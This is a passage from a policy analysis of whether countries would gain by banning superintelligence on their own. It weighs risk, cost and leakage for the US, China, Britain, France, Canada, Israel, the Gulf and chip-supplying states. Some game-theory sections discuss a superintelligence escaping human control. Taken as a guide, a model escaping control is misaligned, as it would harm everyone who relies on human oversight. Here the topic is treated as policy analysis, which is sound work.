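
However bad losing control would be, it doesn't affect whether a country gains by stopping alone, because the rival's race carries the same 15% risk. The game ends when somebody builds superintelligence, and only the winner's safety level counts, so a second racer adds no danger. A ban by one country therefore changes who wins but not the chance of catastrophe, which is the catch-up argument in mathematical form.

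The game therefore supports a more limited step than a ban, in which a country that is clearly ahead gives up part of its lead to improve safety.

### When a lone ban could still pay

The result reverses if racing raises the total risk. Let r₁ be the chance of catastrophe when only the rival carries on, and r₂ the chance when both countries race. If the winner takes everything, a lone ban is better when

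C > P × (1 − r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)

In the game, r₂ and r₁ are equal, so no finite harm from losing control is large enough to justify stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser of a real race might go on to build its own superintelligence. Suppose it always does, and each system has an independent 15% chance of escaping control. Then r₂ is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, while r₁ is still 15%. In that case, the leader should stop alone if losing control is more than five times as bad as a safe win is good.

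This example depends on a second superintelligence still being possible after the first. A country that won everything might well stop its rival from finishing its own, and then r₂ would be close to 15% again.

Competition could also make each developer less careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race creates pressure to finish superintelligence before developers can adequately control it. It also argues that the decisive military advantage usually cited to justify racing would require a system that improves very fast and can defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. But developers are most likely to lose control of a system that improves very fast, and one strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that made it.

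If superintelligence arrived gradually instead, other countries could keep up, and the winner's advantage would be smaller. With W at 0.3, the leader's loss from a lone ban falls from 0.75 to 0.22. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spying to keep any advantage from lasting.

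A race also adds the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear power might attack a rival's data centres rather than let the rival break the nuclear balance. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war over research that still looks harmless, but think a government might risk one once a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. A country that had given up superintelligence would give its rivals less reason to attack, but it might still be tempted to attack a rival that carried on.

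A lone ban could also raise the total risk. Suppose American developers ran a 10% chance of losing control and Chinese developers 20%. In the original game, with the United States winning 88% of the time, the overall risk would be about 11%. After an American ban, it would be 20%. Nobody has good evidence on which country's developers would be safer at that point, but a country that bans superintelligence because it takes the danger seriously is probably one of the more careful ones. This is MIRI's worry about partial halts, and it counts more against a lone ban by the leader than against one by the follower.

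A ban could also be worthwhile because the rival might follow. Suppose neither country builds superintelligence if both ban it, and each values this outcome at half a safe win. In the original game, with C at 10, an American ban would be worthwhile if it made China at least 37% likely to stop, assuming China would otherwise certainly have continued. With C at 100, a 5% chance would be enough. The required chance would be lower if the United States could see within a few months that China was not following and restart before losing its lead.

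People who fear superintelligence can reasonably disagree about a lone American ban. Someone who thinks that losing control means extinction may put C in the hundreds and so accept a small chance that China follows, while someone who puts C at 10 would first need good evidence that China would follow. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed others would. That supports an agreement whose members can check on each other much more than it supports stopping first and hoping others follow.

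### China as the first mover

In the original game, China, the follower, has a higher threshold because its pause makes the world only slightly safer. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both countries race. An American pause lowers it to 5.7%, since the careful American project usually wins. A Chinese pause lowers it only to 14.6%, because the United States would probably have won anyway. Pausing would also cut China's chance of winning from 12% to 3%.

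The order changes with a ban instead of a pause. China's loss from a lone ban is 0.12 × 0.85, or 0.10, against 0.75 for the United States. China loses less because it probably wasn't going to win. If both countries would otherwise have built superintelligence, each with its own 15% risk, China should stop alone once C exceeds 0.7.

China's leaders may not see it that way. If the American lead is only a few months, they could rate their chances well above 12%, and their loss from stopping would rise in proportion. They would also have to trust the United States with the technology while it openly tried to stay ahead of them.

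China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so by the earlier calculation its ban would end between 2% and 8% of frontier development. The most capable models would arrive at about the same time as they would without the ban, because American developers make them. Chinese companies would publish no new open models.

The larger effect of a Chinese ban would be on the United States. The American lead over the next country would be much longer than its lead over China, so the United States could stop for longer without being overtaken. A Chinese ban would also remove the American Enterprise Institute's main objection to an American one. If it raised the chance of an American ban by ten percentage points, it would stop a further 1.4% to 5.8% of the world's frontier development in expectation. The higher figure is more realistic than it would be without a Chinese ban, because China could not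 take over the displaced work.

All this requires the United States to believe that China had stopped. The Soviet Union secretly breached the Biological Weapons Convention, so an American government would want more evidence than a published law. China could make its ban more credible by letting foreign inspectors see how its largest data centres were using their chips, but that would give a rival a close look at its industry.

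### What the two governments say

Neither government has announced any limit on how capable AI may become. President Trump has presented AI as a contest, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In the game, his claim corresponds to a winner's advantage close to 1, where a country loses most by banning superintelligence alone. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

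At the White House on 24 September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards and human control of AI, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Xi may well mean it, but China is behind and would also gain from any limit that slowed the United States.

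The two governments agreed that week to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which makes them sound closer to a ban than they are. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's official text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to an "AI Dialogue".

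Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help prepare for verifying a ban, but it doesn't let either country see what the other is training.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

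Bessent said another result of the meeting was that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Both countries could keep such a promise while building more capable systems as fast as they can.

Roussel and colleagues think that since 2023 governments have come to see losing control as a worse outcome. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Britain's 2023 safety summit and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public, and it predates Trump's statements this autumn. A better sign of change would be an American or Chinese proposal to limit training in a way that the other side could check. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December,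 where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

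## Countries that host some AI developers or data centres

Among the countries that host only part of the work, the United Kingdom comes closest to avoiding the dilemma. A British ban would probably end between 0.15% and 5% of the world's frontier development, because Google could move much of its London laboratory's work to California. It would probably cost Britain no more than about 0.2% of GDP in the first year, and Britain has more influence over AI policy than its share of the work suggests. A French ban would put more at risk than a British one and stop less. Bans in Canada and Israel would stop very little, and a ban in the Gulf would mostly change where American companies put their chips.

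### Google DeepMind in London

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its Californian laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined laboratory develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. It is based in London and has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly.

DeepMind, which is based in London, earns its income by doing research for the rest of Google, and its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* puts that income at £1,325 million in 2024. It owns almost no equipment. Its physical assets had a book value of £176,000, and its use of electricity and heat averaged about 0.8 megawatts. By comparison, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 megawatts of AI capacity running by December 2025. DeepMind must therefore train its largest models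 in data centres that belong to other parts of Google. If Britain banned the work, other Google researchers could use the chips in those data centres.

Google doesn't publish how many people work for DeepMind in London, and the London company's accounts don't show it, because other companies in the group employ the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that two unions wanted to represent around 1,000 staff tied to the London office. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates DeepMind's British workforce at 1,000 to 2,000. The higher figure seems more likely, because other Google companies charged the London company £1.01 billion for staff in 2024, which would be about £1 million each for 1,000 people or £500,000 each for 2,000.

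Estimates of DeepMind's worldwide staff range from 4,013, in Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, to 7,000 on TrueUp, a jobs site. If 2,000 of them work in London, the city has between 29% and 50% of the total. It has 13 of the 49 vacancies on TrueUp, or 27%. London probably does a smaller share of the frontier research, perhaps 10% to 35%, because some of its teams work on scientific problems such as protein structure and most of Gemini's leaders are now in California.

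Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini and frontier research in August 2026, while Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since founding it, became its chair and stayed in London, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu had already moved to California. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI coding, had also moved there, The Straits Times reported in *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that power was shifting away from London. Google disputed this and said much of the leadership would stay in London. Even if Google is right, it has enough senior people in California to run Gemini without its London office.

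Google could reassign a banned project within days, because neither the chips nor the code depends on the London office. Moving the researchers would take longer because they would need visas and housing, and some would refuse to go. Most of the work could probably restart within three months, but Google would lose the knowledge of the people who stayed behind. Leakage over the first year might be between 50% and 90%.

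### What a British ban would stop

Britain hosts few AI chips. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, estimates that Britain has about 3% of the world's computing power, or 1.8 gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI, expects all of Europe to have only about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, so most of Britain's computing power must be in ordinary data centres. Most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries, so Britain probably has less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

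OpenAI's Stargate UK project would have made little difference to this. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that the company had planned to install 8,000 chips in north-east England, and up to 31,000 over time, before it paused the project in April. The world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May, according to Epoch AI. Even if each of the 31,000 chips were as powerful as three H100s, they would have made up less than 0.5% of that total.

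The direct effect of a ban would therefore come almost entirely from the people who could no longer do the work in Britain. The table gives a low and a high estimate for a law that bans frontier development, including work by British teams using chips overseas.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Google's share of the world's frontier development | 15% | 25% |
| London's share of Google's frontier research | 10% | 35% |
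| Other developers' work in Britain, as a share of the world's | 0% | 1.25% |
| British share of the world's frontier development | 1.5% | 10% |
| Leakage in the first year | 90% | 50% |
| Direct effect | 0.15% | 5% |

Google's share of frontier development is an assumption. If the five developers with the most compute did equal amounts of this work, each would do a fifth. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it also needs chips for search, YouTube and its cloud customers. The high estimate includes a little for other developers' London offices. Anthropic is taking space there for 800 people. OpenAI had around 30 researchers in London when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States, according to City AM.

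Even the upper estimate of 5% may be too high, because it treats London's share of the researchers as its share of the work. If chips limit progress more than people do, Google could lose a third of its researchers but much less than a third of its output. The estimate would be too low if a few people in London had ideas that nobody elsewhere could replace.

Neither estimate implies much delay to the most capable models, because OpenAI and Anthropic would continue their work in California. The delay would be longest if Google were ahead when the law took effect, and Google's position changes quickly. In August, its best released model trailed those of at least five other developers, but in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its new Gemini 4 Carbon first.

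### What it would cost Britain

The table below gives rough first-year costs for the same ban, using the methods from the American estimates and a British GDP of about £3 trillion.

| Loss in the first year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Work at AI laboratories | £0.1 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Data-centre investment | None | £0.8 billion |
| Access to foreign AI | None | £3 billion |
| Expected cost of retaliation | £0.1 billion | £0.6 billion |
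| Total | £0.2 billion (under 0.01% of GDP) | £5.9 billion (0.2% of GDP) |

In the low case, Google moves the banned projects to California but keeps its London office for science, safety and ordinary products, and Britain loses only a tenth of DeepMind's income. In the high case, DeepMind leaves Britain altogether, other laboratories close their London research offices, and none of the researchers finds comparable work in the country. That last outcome is unlikely, since many of them could earn high salaries elsewhere in technology or finance.

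The investment figure depends on how much of the promised money would have arrived without a ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* describes a wider £31 billion package of technology investments, mostly from American companies. Spread over five years, this would be £6.2 billion a year. The high case assumes that a ban drives away half of this annual spending, that half of the lost spending would have gone on imports, and that half of the affected workers and equipment are employed elsewhere.

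Promised investment is a poor guide to what Britain could lose. In July 2025 the UK government counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous 12 months. At a typical cost of $40–50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for more than a gigawatt of capacity, around half of what all of Europe is likely to have by the end of this year, so much of the money must have been promised but not yet spent. OpenAI paused Stargate UK because of energy costs and regulation, so its loss can't be blamed on a ban, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quoted the company as still exploring the project.

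Lost access to foreign AI is the largest item in the high case, which assumes that British businesses gain 1% of GDP from foreign models and lose a tenth of that gain because developers withdraw their best models. The table bases the cost of retaliation on British goods exports to the United States, which are worth about 2% of GDP. A tariff that cut those exports by a tenth would cost Britain £6 billion. The chance of such a tariff is 2% in the low case and 10% in the high case.

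In the longer term, Britain could also lose companies that DeepMind's researchers would otherwise have started there. David Silver, a distinguished researcher in the London office, left this year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. People with similar plans might choose Paris or San Francisco if they weren't sure British law would allow their research.

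DeepMind's profits and models already belong to an American company, so Britain would not lose a national champion in the usual sense. The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain should concentrate on using frontier models rather than try to compete in training them. A politician who agreed would have little reason to oppose a ban on development, as long as people in Britain could still buy the best AI from abroad.

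### The AI Security Institute and the G20

Google DeepMind and other laboratories let Britain's AI Security Institute test their frontier models under voluntary agreements (Fortune, 2025). A British ban based on the institute's findings would be more persuasive to other governments than one made without them, and British officials could share at least some of the results.

A ban could also weaken the institute, because developers give it their models voluntarily and a company that disliked the law or feared prosecution might stop. Foreign governments might also give the institute's findings less weight if they distrusted its separate research partnership with DeepMind, agreed in December 2025. Fortune raised the concern that the partnership might affect how objectively the institute tests DeepMind's models. William Isaac, who heads responsibility at DeepMind, answered that the partnership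 was separate from testing and that the researchers would publish their results.

In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, France, Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. A British prime minister could therefore raise a ban with most of the governments that matter to it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the MPs and peers who wrote to Andy Burnham in September asked for "a coalition of the willing". Such a coalition may be more realistic than an agreement of the whole G20, which decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

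Britain has the institute and the presidency whether or not it passes a ban, so only the extra influence that comes from the ban counts as a follow-on effect. A prime minister who had already passed a ban could offer other governments a working law and wouldn't have to explain why Britain was asking them to go first. But the summit needs American cooperation, and Donald Trump opposes strong regulation of AI. His government might treat talk of a ban as an attack on American companies and refuse to discuss even testing or incident reporting.

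Suppose a British ban changed the chance of an American ban by between −0.5 and +2 percentage points. An American ban with 20% leakage would end 57.6% of the world's frontier development, so the follow-on effect would be between −0.3% and +1.2%. Adding the direct effect gives a total between about −0.1% and +6.2%. The upper estimate of influence is higher than for Arvia, the small host, because of the institute and the presidency. However, no earlier first mover of Britain's size clearly changed the policy of the largest participant.

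The dilemma therefore only partly applies to Britain, which has a low national stake and influence beyond its share. But its AI assets are mostly people and files, which can move abroad, and this weakens the case for choosing it. A ban's direct effect will also shrink if Google keeps moving its leaders to California. Anyone relying on the high estimate should first check how much Gemini research is still in London.

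### France, Canada and Israel

Mistral AI, which three researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is the leading European developer of language models, but it is well behind the frontier. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, while the leading American training runs used 100,000 or more. If France hosted 0.5% of the world's frontier development and half of it moved abroad, a French ban would end 0.25% of the world's total, the same share as a ban in Arvia.

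France would give up more than Arvia for that result. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and President Emmanuel Macron has publicly encouraged people to use its chatbot instead of American ones. The company matters to French politicians because it gives European governments and businesses an alternative to American and Chinese AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave Mistral's current products legal, but investors would conclude that the company could never catch up with the leaders.

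France also expects many more data centres. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have nearly 8 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, which would be 37% of Europe's almost 21 gigawatts and about 2% of the world's total. The forecast assumes that companies build most of what they have announced. Foreign developers could use much of this capacity. A badly worded law could drive away the investment without stopping much frontier development.

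French legislators may not be free to pass a broad ban. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent member states from adding their own restrictions on AI development unless the act allows them, though it leaves national security to governments. An EU-wide ban would avoid this problem and affect more of the industry, but France would need other member states to agree. A ban in France alone would put the country's national champion at risk and stop little frontier work.

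Canada has a similar company, Toronto-based Cohere, but less depends on it. Cohere makes models that businesses can run on their own systems. Its Command A model, released in 2025, needed only two advanced chips to run, so Cohere was competing more on cost and privacy than on capability. The federal government has promised it up to C$240 million towards computing capacity, making it a national champion of sorts. A law against superintelligence would affect almost none of Cohere's current business.

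American retaliation would worry a Canadian government more than the loss of Cohere. Canada's exports of goods to the United States are worth roughly a sixth of its GDP. If a new tariff cut those exports by a tenth, the loss would be about 1.7% of GDP, and a 10% chance of that gives an expected cost of 0.17% of GDP. Canada quickly retreated over its digital services tax, which suggests its government would take even a small chance of retaliation seriously.

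A Canadian ban could be useful if the United States later passed one, because developers might move north. Europe 2031 lists two announced Canadian projects, of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts. Suppose an American ban had 20% leakage, so that 14.4% of the world's frontier development restarted abroad, and a tenth of this went to Canada. If a Canadian ban stopped half of the development that moved to Canada, it would add 0.7 percentage points to the American ban's effect. With a 5% chance of an American ban, the expected gain is under 0.04 percentage points.

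Canada may have more influence than these figures suggest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI, live there and have called for a prohibition on superintelligence. A government that acted on their advice would get attention abroad, though that advice is already public. Canada has a low stake in frontier AI but depends on trade with the United States, so it escapes the dilemma only if the United States tolerates the ban.

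A narrow ban would affect Safe Superintelligence more directly than any other company in these three countries. It has offices in Tel Aviv, Israel, and Palo Alto, California. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 only to build superintelligence. In April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had not released a product.

Outsiders have little evidence of how close Safe Superintelligence is to the frontier. Its founders' record suggests it might make an important discovery, but it had raised only about $3 billion, a fifth of what Anthropic may pay in a year to use xAI's chips. Assume the company did 0.5% of the world's frontier development, half of it in Tel Aviv. If 90% of the Tel Aviv work moved to Palo Alto after an Israeli ban, the ban would end 0.025% of the world's frontier development.

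Israel would lose few jobs from the ban, and the company is as much American as Israeli. The government would probably worry more about its armed forces, which rely on having better technology than their neighbours. A law that covered only superintelligence would take nothing from them today, but an Israeli government might still be reluctant to give up a future weapon if Iran did not. Israel would lose less from a ban than France would, but its ban would stop almost nothing, because the company could move the work to an office it already has abroad.

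### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia mainly offer AI companies land, electricity and money. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. If the companies finished all of them by 2031, the two countries would have about 2% of the world's AI compute.

Working capacity is much smaller. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, or 4%, in 2026. Even on schedule, that would be less than 1% of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide at the start of the year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that an Emirati site takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, the fastest of the ten countries they studied, but this leaves out delays from the war in Iran. A further delay of a year and a half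 would drop the Emirates from first to fourth in their ranking. Epoch AI warned in April that the war could slow construction in the Gulf and disrupt the region's investment in AI.

A ban on frontier training in the Gulf would probably stop very little of it. Suppose an American company trains its next model in Abu Dhabi and answers customers' questions from a data centre in Texas. If the Emirates banned the training, the company could train in Texas and answer questions from Abu Dhabi instead. The chips in both places would stay in use, and training would be delayed by perhaps a few weeks. Switching would be harder if the company had built a site in Abu Dhabi too large to match anywhere else, but no Gulf site is that hard to replace yet.

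A ban on all AI data centres would at least prevent this swap. But chipmakers already produce nearly as many AI chips as they can, so, according to Europe 2031, the location of data centres should have little effect on the world total. Nvidia would sell the chips intended for Abu Dhabi to another buyer, who would still need a site with power. Where such sites are scarce, the chips might sit unused for some months. That delay is the main direct effect a Gulf ban could have on new capacity.

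A host government can cut the power to chips already in the country or stop them from leaving. How much else it controls depends on the contract. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* found that four deals between American companies and the two countries varied widely in how much operational control the companies kept and how much sovereignty the host had. If the Emirates shut down 200 megawatts of working chips, half of which were doing frontier development, it would initially stop roughly 0.3% of the world's total. With 90% leakage over the year, the direct effect would be about 0.03%.

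The cost would depend heavily on the type of ban. Both governments want AI to provide income as the world uses less oil, so giving up data centres would damage a central part of their economic plans. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, which would lose value if a ban spread to other countries. A ban on frontier training alone would be much cheaper, since data centres could still earn money by running existing models.

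If the Gulf banned superintelligence, the buildings and power plants would have to stay, but the chips and the people who use them could move, and most of the developers are American. A Gulf ban would be more useful if it came before an American one, so that developers couldn't move there to escape it. Even then, Washington could do much to prevent that itself by refusing export licences and forbidding American companies to train models there. For either country acting alone, a broad ban would cost a great deal, and a narrow one would move the training to another site.

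## Countries that supply the chips

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands host very little frontier AI development, but almost nobody can do it without chips that their companies make or help to make. If Taiwan stopped supplying AI chips, the world's AI compute a year later could be less than half what it would otherwise have been. South Korea could have nearly as much effect by withholding memory, and would lose much less income than Taiwan. But all three countries rely on the United States for protection, and it would lose more than any other buyer, so they escape the dilemma only if they can bear the US response.

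### The steps in making an AI chip

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. Japanese companies make about half of the silicon wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips. They also make most of the photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes nearly all the machines that apply photoresist for the most advanced chips.

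A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one layer of circuits onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. It buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes their light sources in California. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers. ASML leads that market too, but Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell DUV machines.

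TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors by printing and etching dozens of layers, which takes months. In 2022, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most complex processors and the United States had none, according to ITIF (2025). TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, still came from Taiwan as of January 2026, according to the economics consultancy Chmura.

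Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The last step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the three components most likely to limit production: TSMC's advanced wafers, its packaging, and HBM.

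| Stage | Main suppliers | Nearest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers and photoresist | Japanese companies | Smaller suppliers in Europe, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None |
| Advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (United States) |
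| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |

### Why a domestic ban is not enough

If the Netherlands copied ControlAI's draft and made it a crime to develop superintelligence on Dutch soil, the direct effect would be close to zero. ASML could still sell machines to TSMC, TSMC could still make chips for Nvidia, and American developers could still buy them. A similar ban in Taiwan or South Korea would have just as little direct effect, because their importance to AI comes almost entirely from what they sell abroad. A ban in any of the three countries would have to restrict exports as well to use their position in the supply chain.

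These governments can already restrict exports. The Netherlands requires a licence for ASML's EUV machines and has never allowed the company to ship one to China. It would be harder to restrict only the exports that lead to superintelligence, because neither TSMC nor the Taiwanese government can see whether a buyer uses a chip for frontier training or for something else. Refusing to export chips would therefore stop sales for every kind of AI, with much the same effect as one country banning new data centres in the rest of the world.

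Refusing to supply one country with chips would encourage resale through others, as smuggling into China has shown. The estimates below therefore assume that a government refuses all buyers.

### What a refusal would stop, and how soon

Developers would keep the chips they already have, but a refusal to supply more would still have a large effect because the supply is growing so fast. If the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, in line with Josh You's estimate for recent sales, then stopping all new chips would leave the stock at 40% of what it would have been after one year and 16% after two.

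Developers could delay the effects of this for a while. The five largest use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could double their share by outbidding other users. That would let their compute keep growing at its present rate for about nine months without any new chips. Chips in warehouses or on their way to data centres might add another few months.

No single country's refusal to supply chips would cut off all new supply. For each country, the table gives a guess at the percentage that its refusal would remove after other producers had filled some of the gap. The last two columns are calculated from these guesses.

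| Refusal | New chips lost in year 1 | New chips lost in year 2 | World AI compute below trend after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: AI processors and packaging | 90% | 80% | 54% | 70% |
| South Korea: HBM | 70% | 60% | 42% | 53% |
| Netherlands: new machines and servicing | 50% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Netherlands: new machines only | None | 20% | None | 12% |

A refusal by Taiwan to supply chips would work fastest, because chips leave the island ready to install. The main substitute would be TSMC's plants in Arizona, which the US government would surely keep running. President Donald Trump expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because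 of shortages of workers and water. Nvidia's next range of AI systems alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that the United States cannot realistically become self-sufficient in chips.

A South Korean refusal to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also take effect within months, since a processor without it is of little use for training large models. More of the lost supply would be replaced, though, because Micron could convert lines that now make ordinary memory. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a case in which one country's chipmakers leave a market and foreign competitors pick up the lost sales, and Micron would have strong reason to do the same.

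If ASML merely stopped selling new machines, there would be no shortage of AI chips at first. TSMC would still have its existing machines, and it could give AI companies some of the wafers that now go into phones. A new machine takes months to install and a new plant often takes more than a year to reach full output, so the shortage would begin in the second year and then grow.

Withholding service would take effect much sooner. EUV machines need frequent adjustment, software updates and replacement parts that only ASML can supply, and ASML keeps engineers at its customers' plants to provide them. Without this support, output would probably fall within months. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. But the same machines print chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment, so refusing to service them would do a lot of damage outside AI.

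AI would still improve with less compute. Research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026), found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Some of that decline comes from better chips, but much of it comes from better methods, which researchers would keep finding. Still, if Taiwan refused to supply chips, the largest developers would be about 39% short of their planned compute after two years, even if they took over every AI chip in the world. This estimate assumes they use half of those chips now.

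Chinese companies would also keep making chips, and American officials would object that a refusal lets China win the race. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei then doubled its output every year and no other maker supplied chips to any country, China would not match the American stock of compute until around the middle of 2030. Other Chinese chipmakers would shorten that time, so the objection has some force, but catching up would still be slow.

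It also applies much less to South Korea. A Taiwanese refusal to supply chips would mainly hold back the United States, since TSMC already can't sell its best AI chips to China. A South Korean refusal to supply memory would hold back both countries if it also stopped smuggling. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

### What export controls have done so far

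The Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China are an example of a partial refusal. The Dutch government began requiring licences for some advanced DUV machines in September 2023 and added two older models a year later, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to a summary of a Politico article by the Russian state agency Sputnik. ASML expects about 20% this year.

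Losing Chinese sales has hardly hurt ASML. Its total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). China's share fell largely because other customers bought more. In 2025, China accounted for a third of ASML's sales of about €33 billion, or €11 billion. If ASML sells €42 billion this year, China's 20% share will be a little over €8 billion. ASML could not offset a refusal to supply the companies behind the AI boom in the same way, because those companies made up for the lost Chinese sales.

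Export controls have held back China's chip industry far more than its AI models. Huawei's largest known data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. Yet Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects China's models to be at most nine months behind. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by smuggling chips, renting them and learning from American models. If Taiwan refused all buyers, these substitutes would disappear for everyone, so this would probably delay the best models by more than the controls have delayed China's.

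Controls also push customers to find other suppliers. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, makes a similar argument about servicing. Chinese factories have about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV machine. Fouquet says that other technicians could take over their maintenance, and that a country that learned to do without ASML would never depend on it again. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and EUV machines are much harder to maintain than DUV machines.

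A dispute between Japan and South Korea gives some support to his view. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals, including photoresist for EUV machines, that Korean chip and display makers bought mostly from Japanese companies. Korean factories kept running because Japan went on granting licences and buyers found other sources. South Korea spent heavily on domestic production, Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes, and the government threatened to end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Stopping all exports of the chemicals would have done more harm at first, since photoresist keeps for only a few months.

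### The Dutch dispute with Washington

The United States may soon press the Netherlands to accept losing some of ASML's business. Members of Congress want to attach the MATCH Act to this year's defence bill, with votes expected around mid-December. The act would stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China or servicing those already there. Allies would have 150 days to match the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). After that, the United States could impose them itself.

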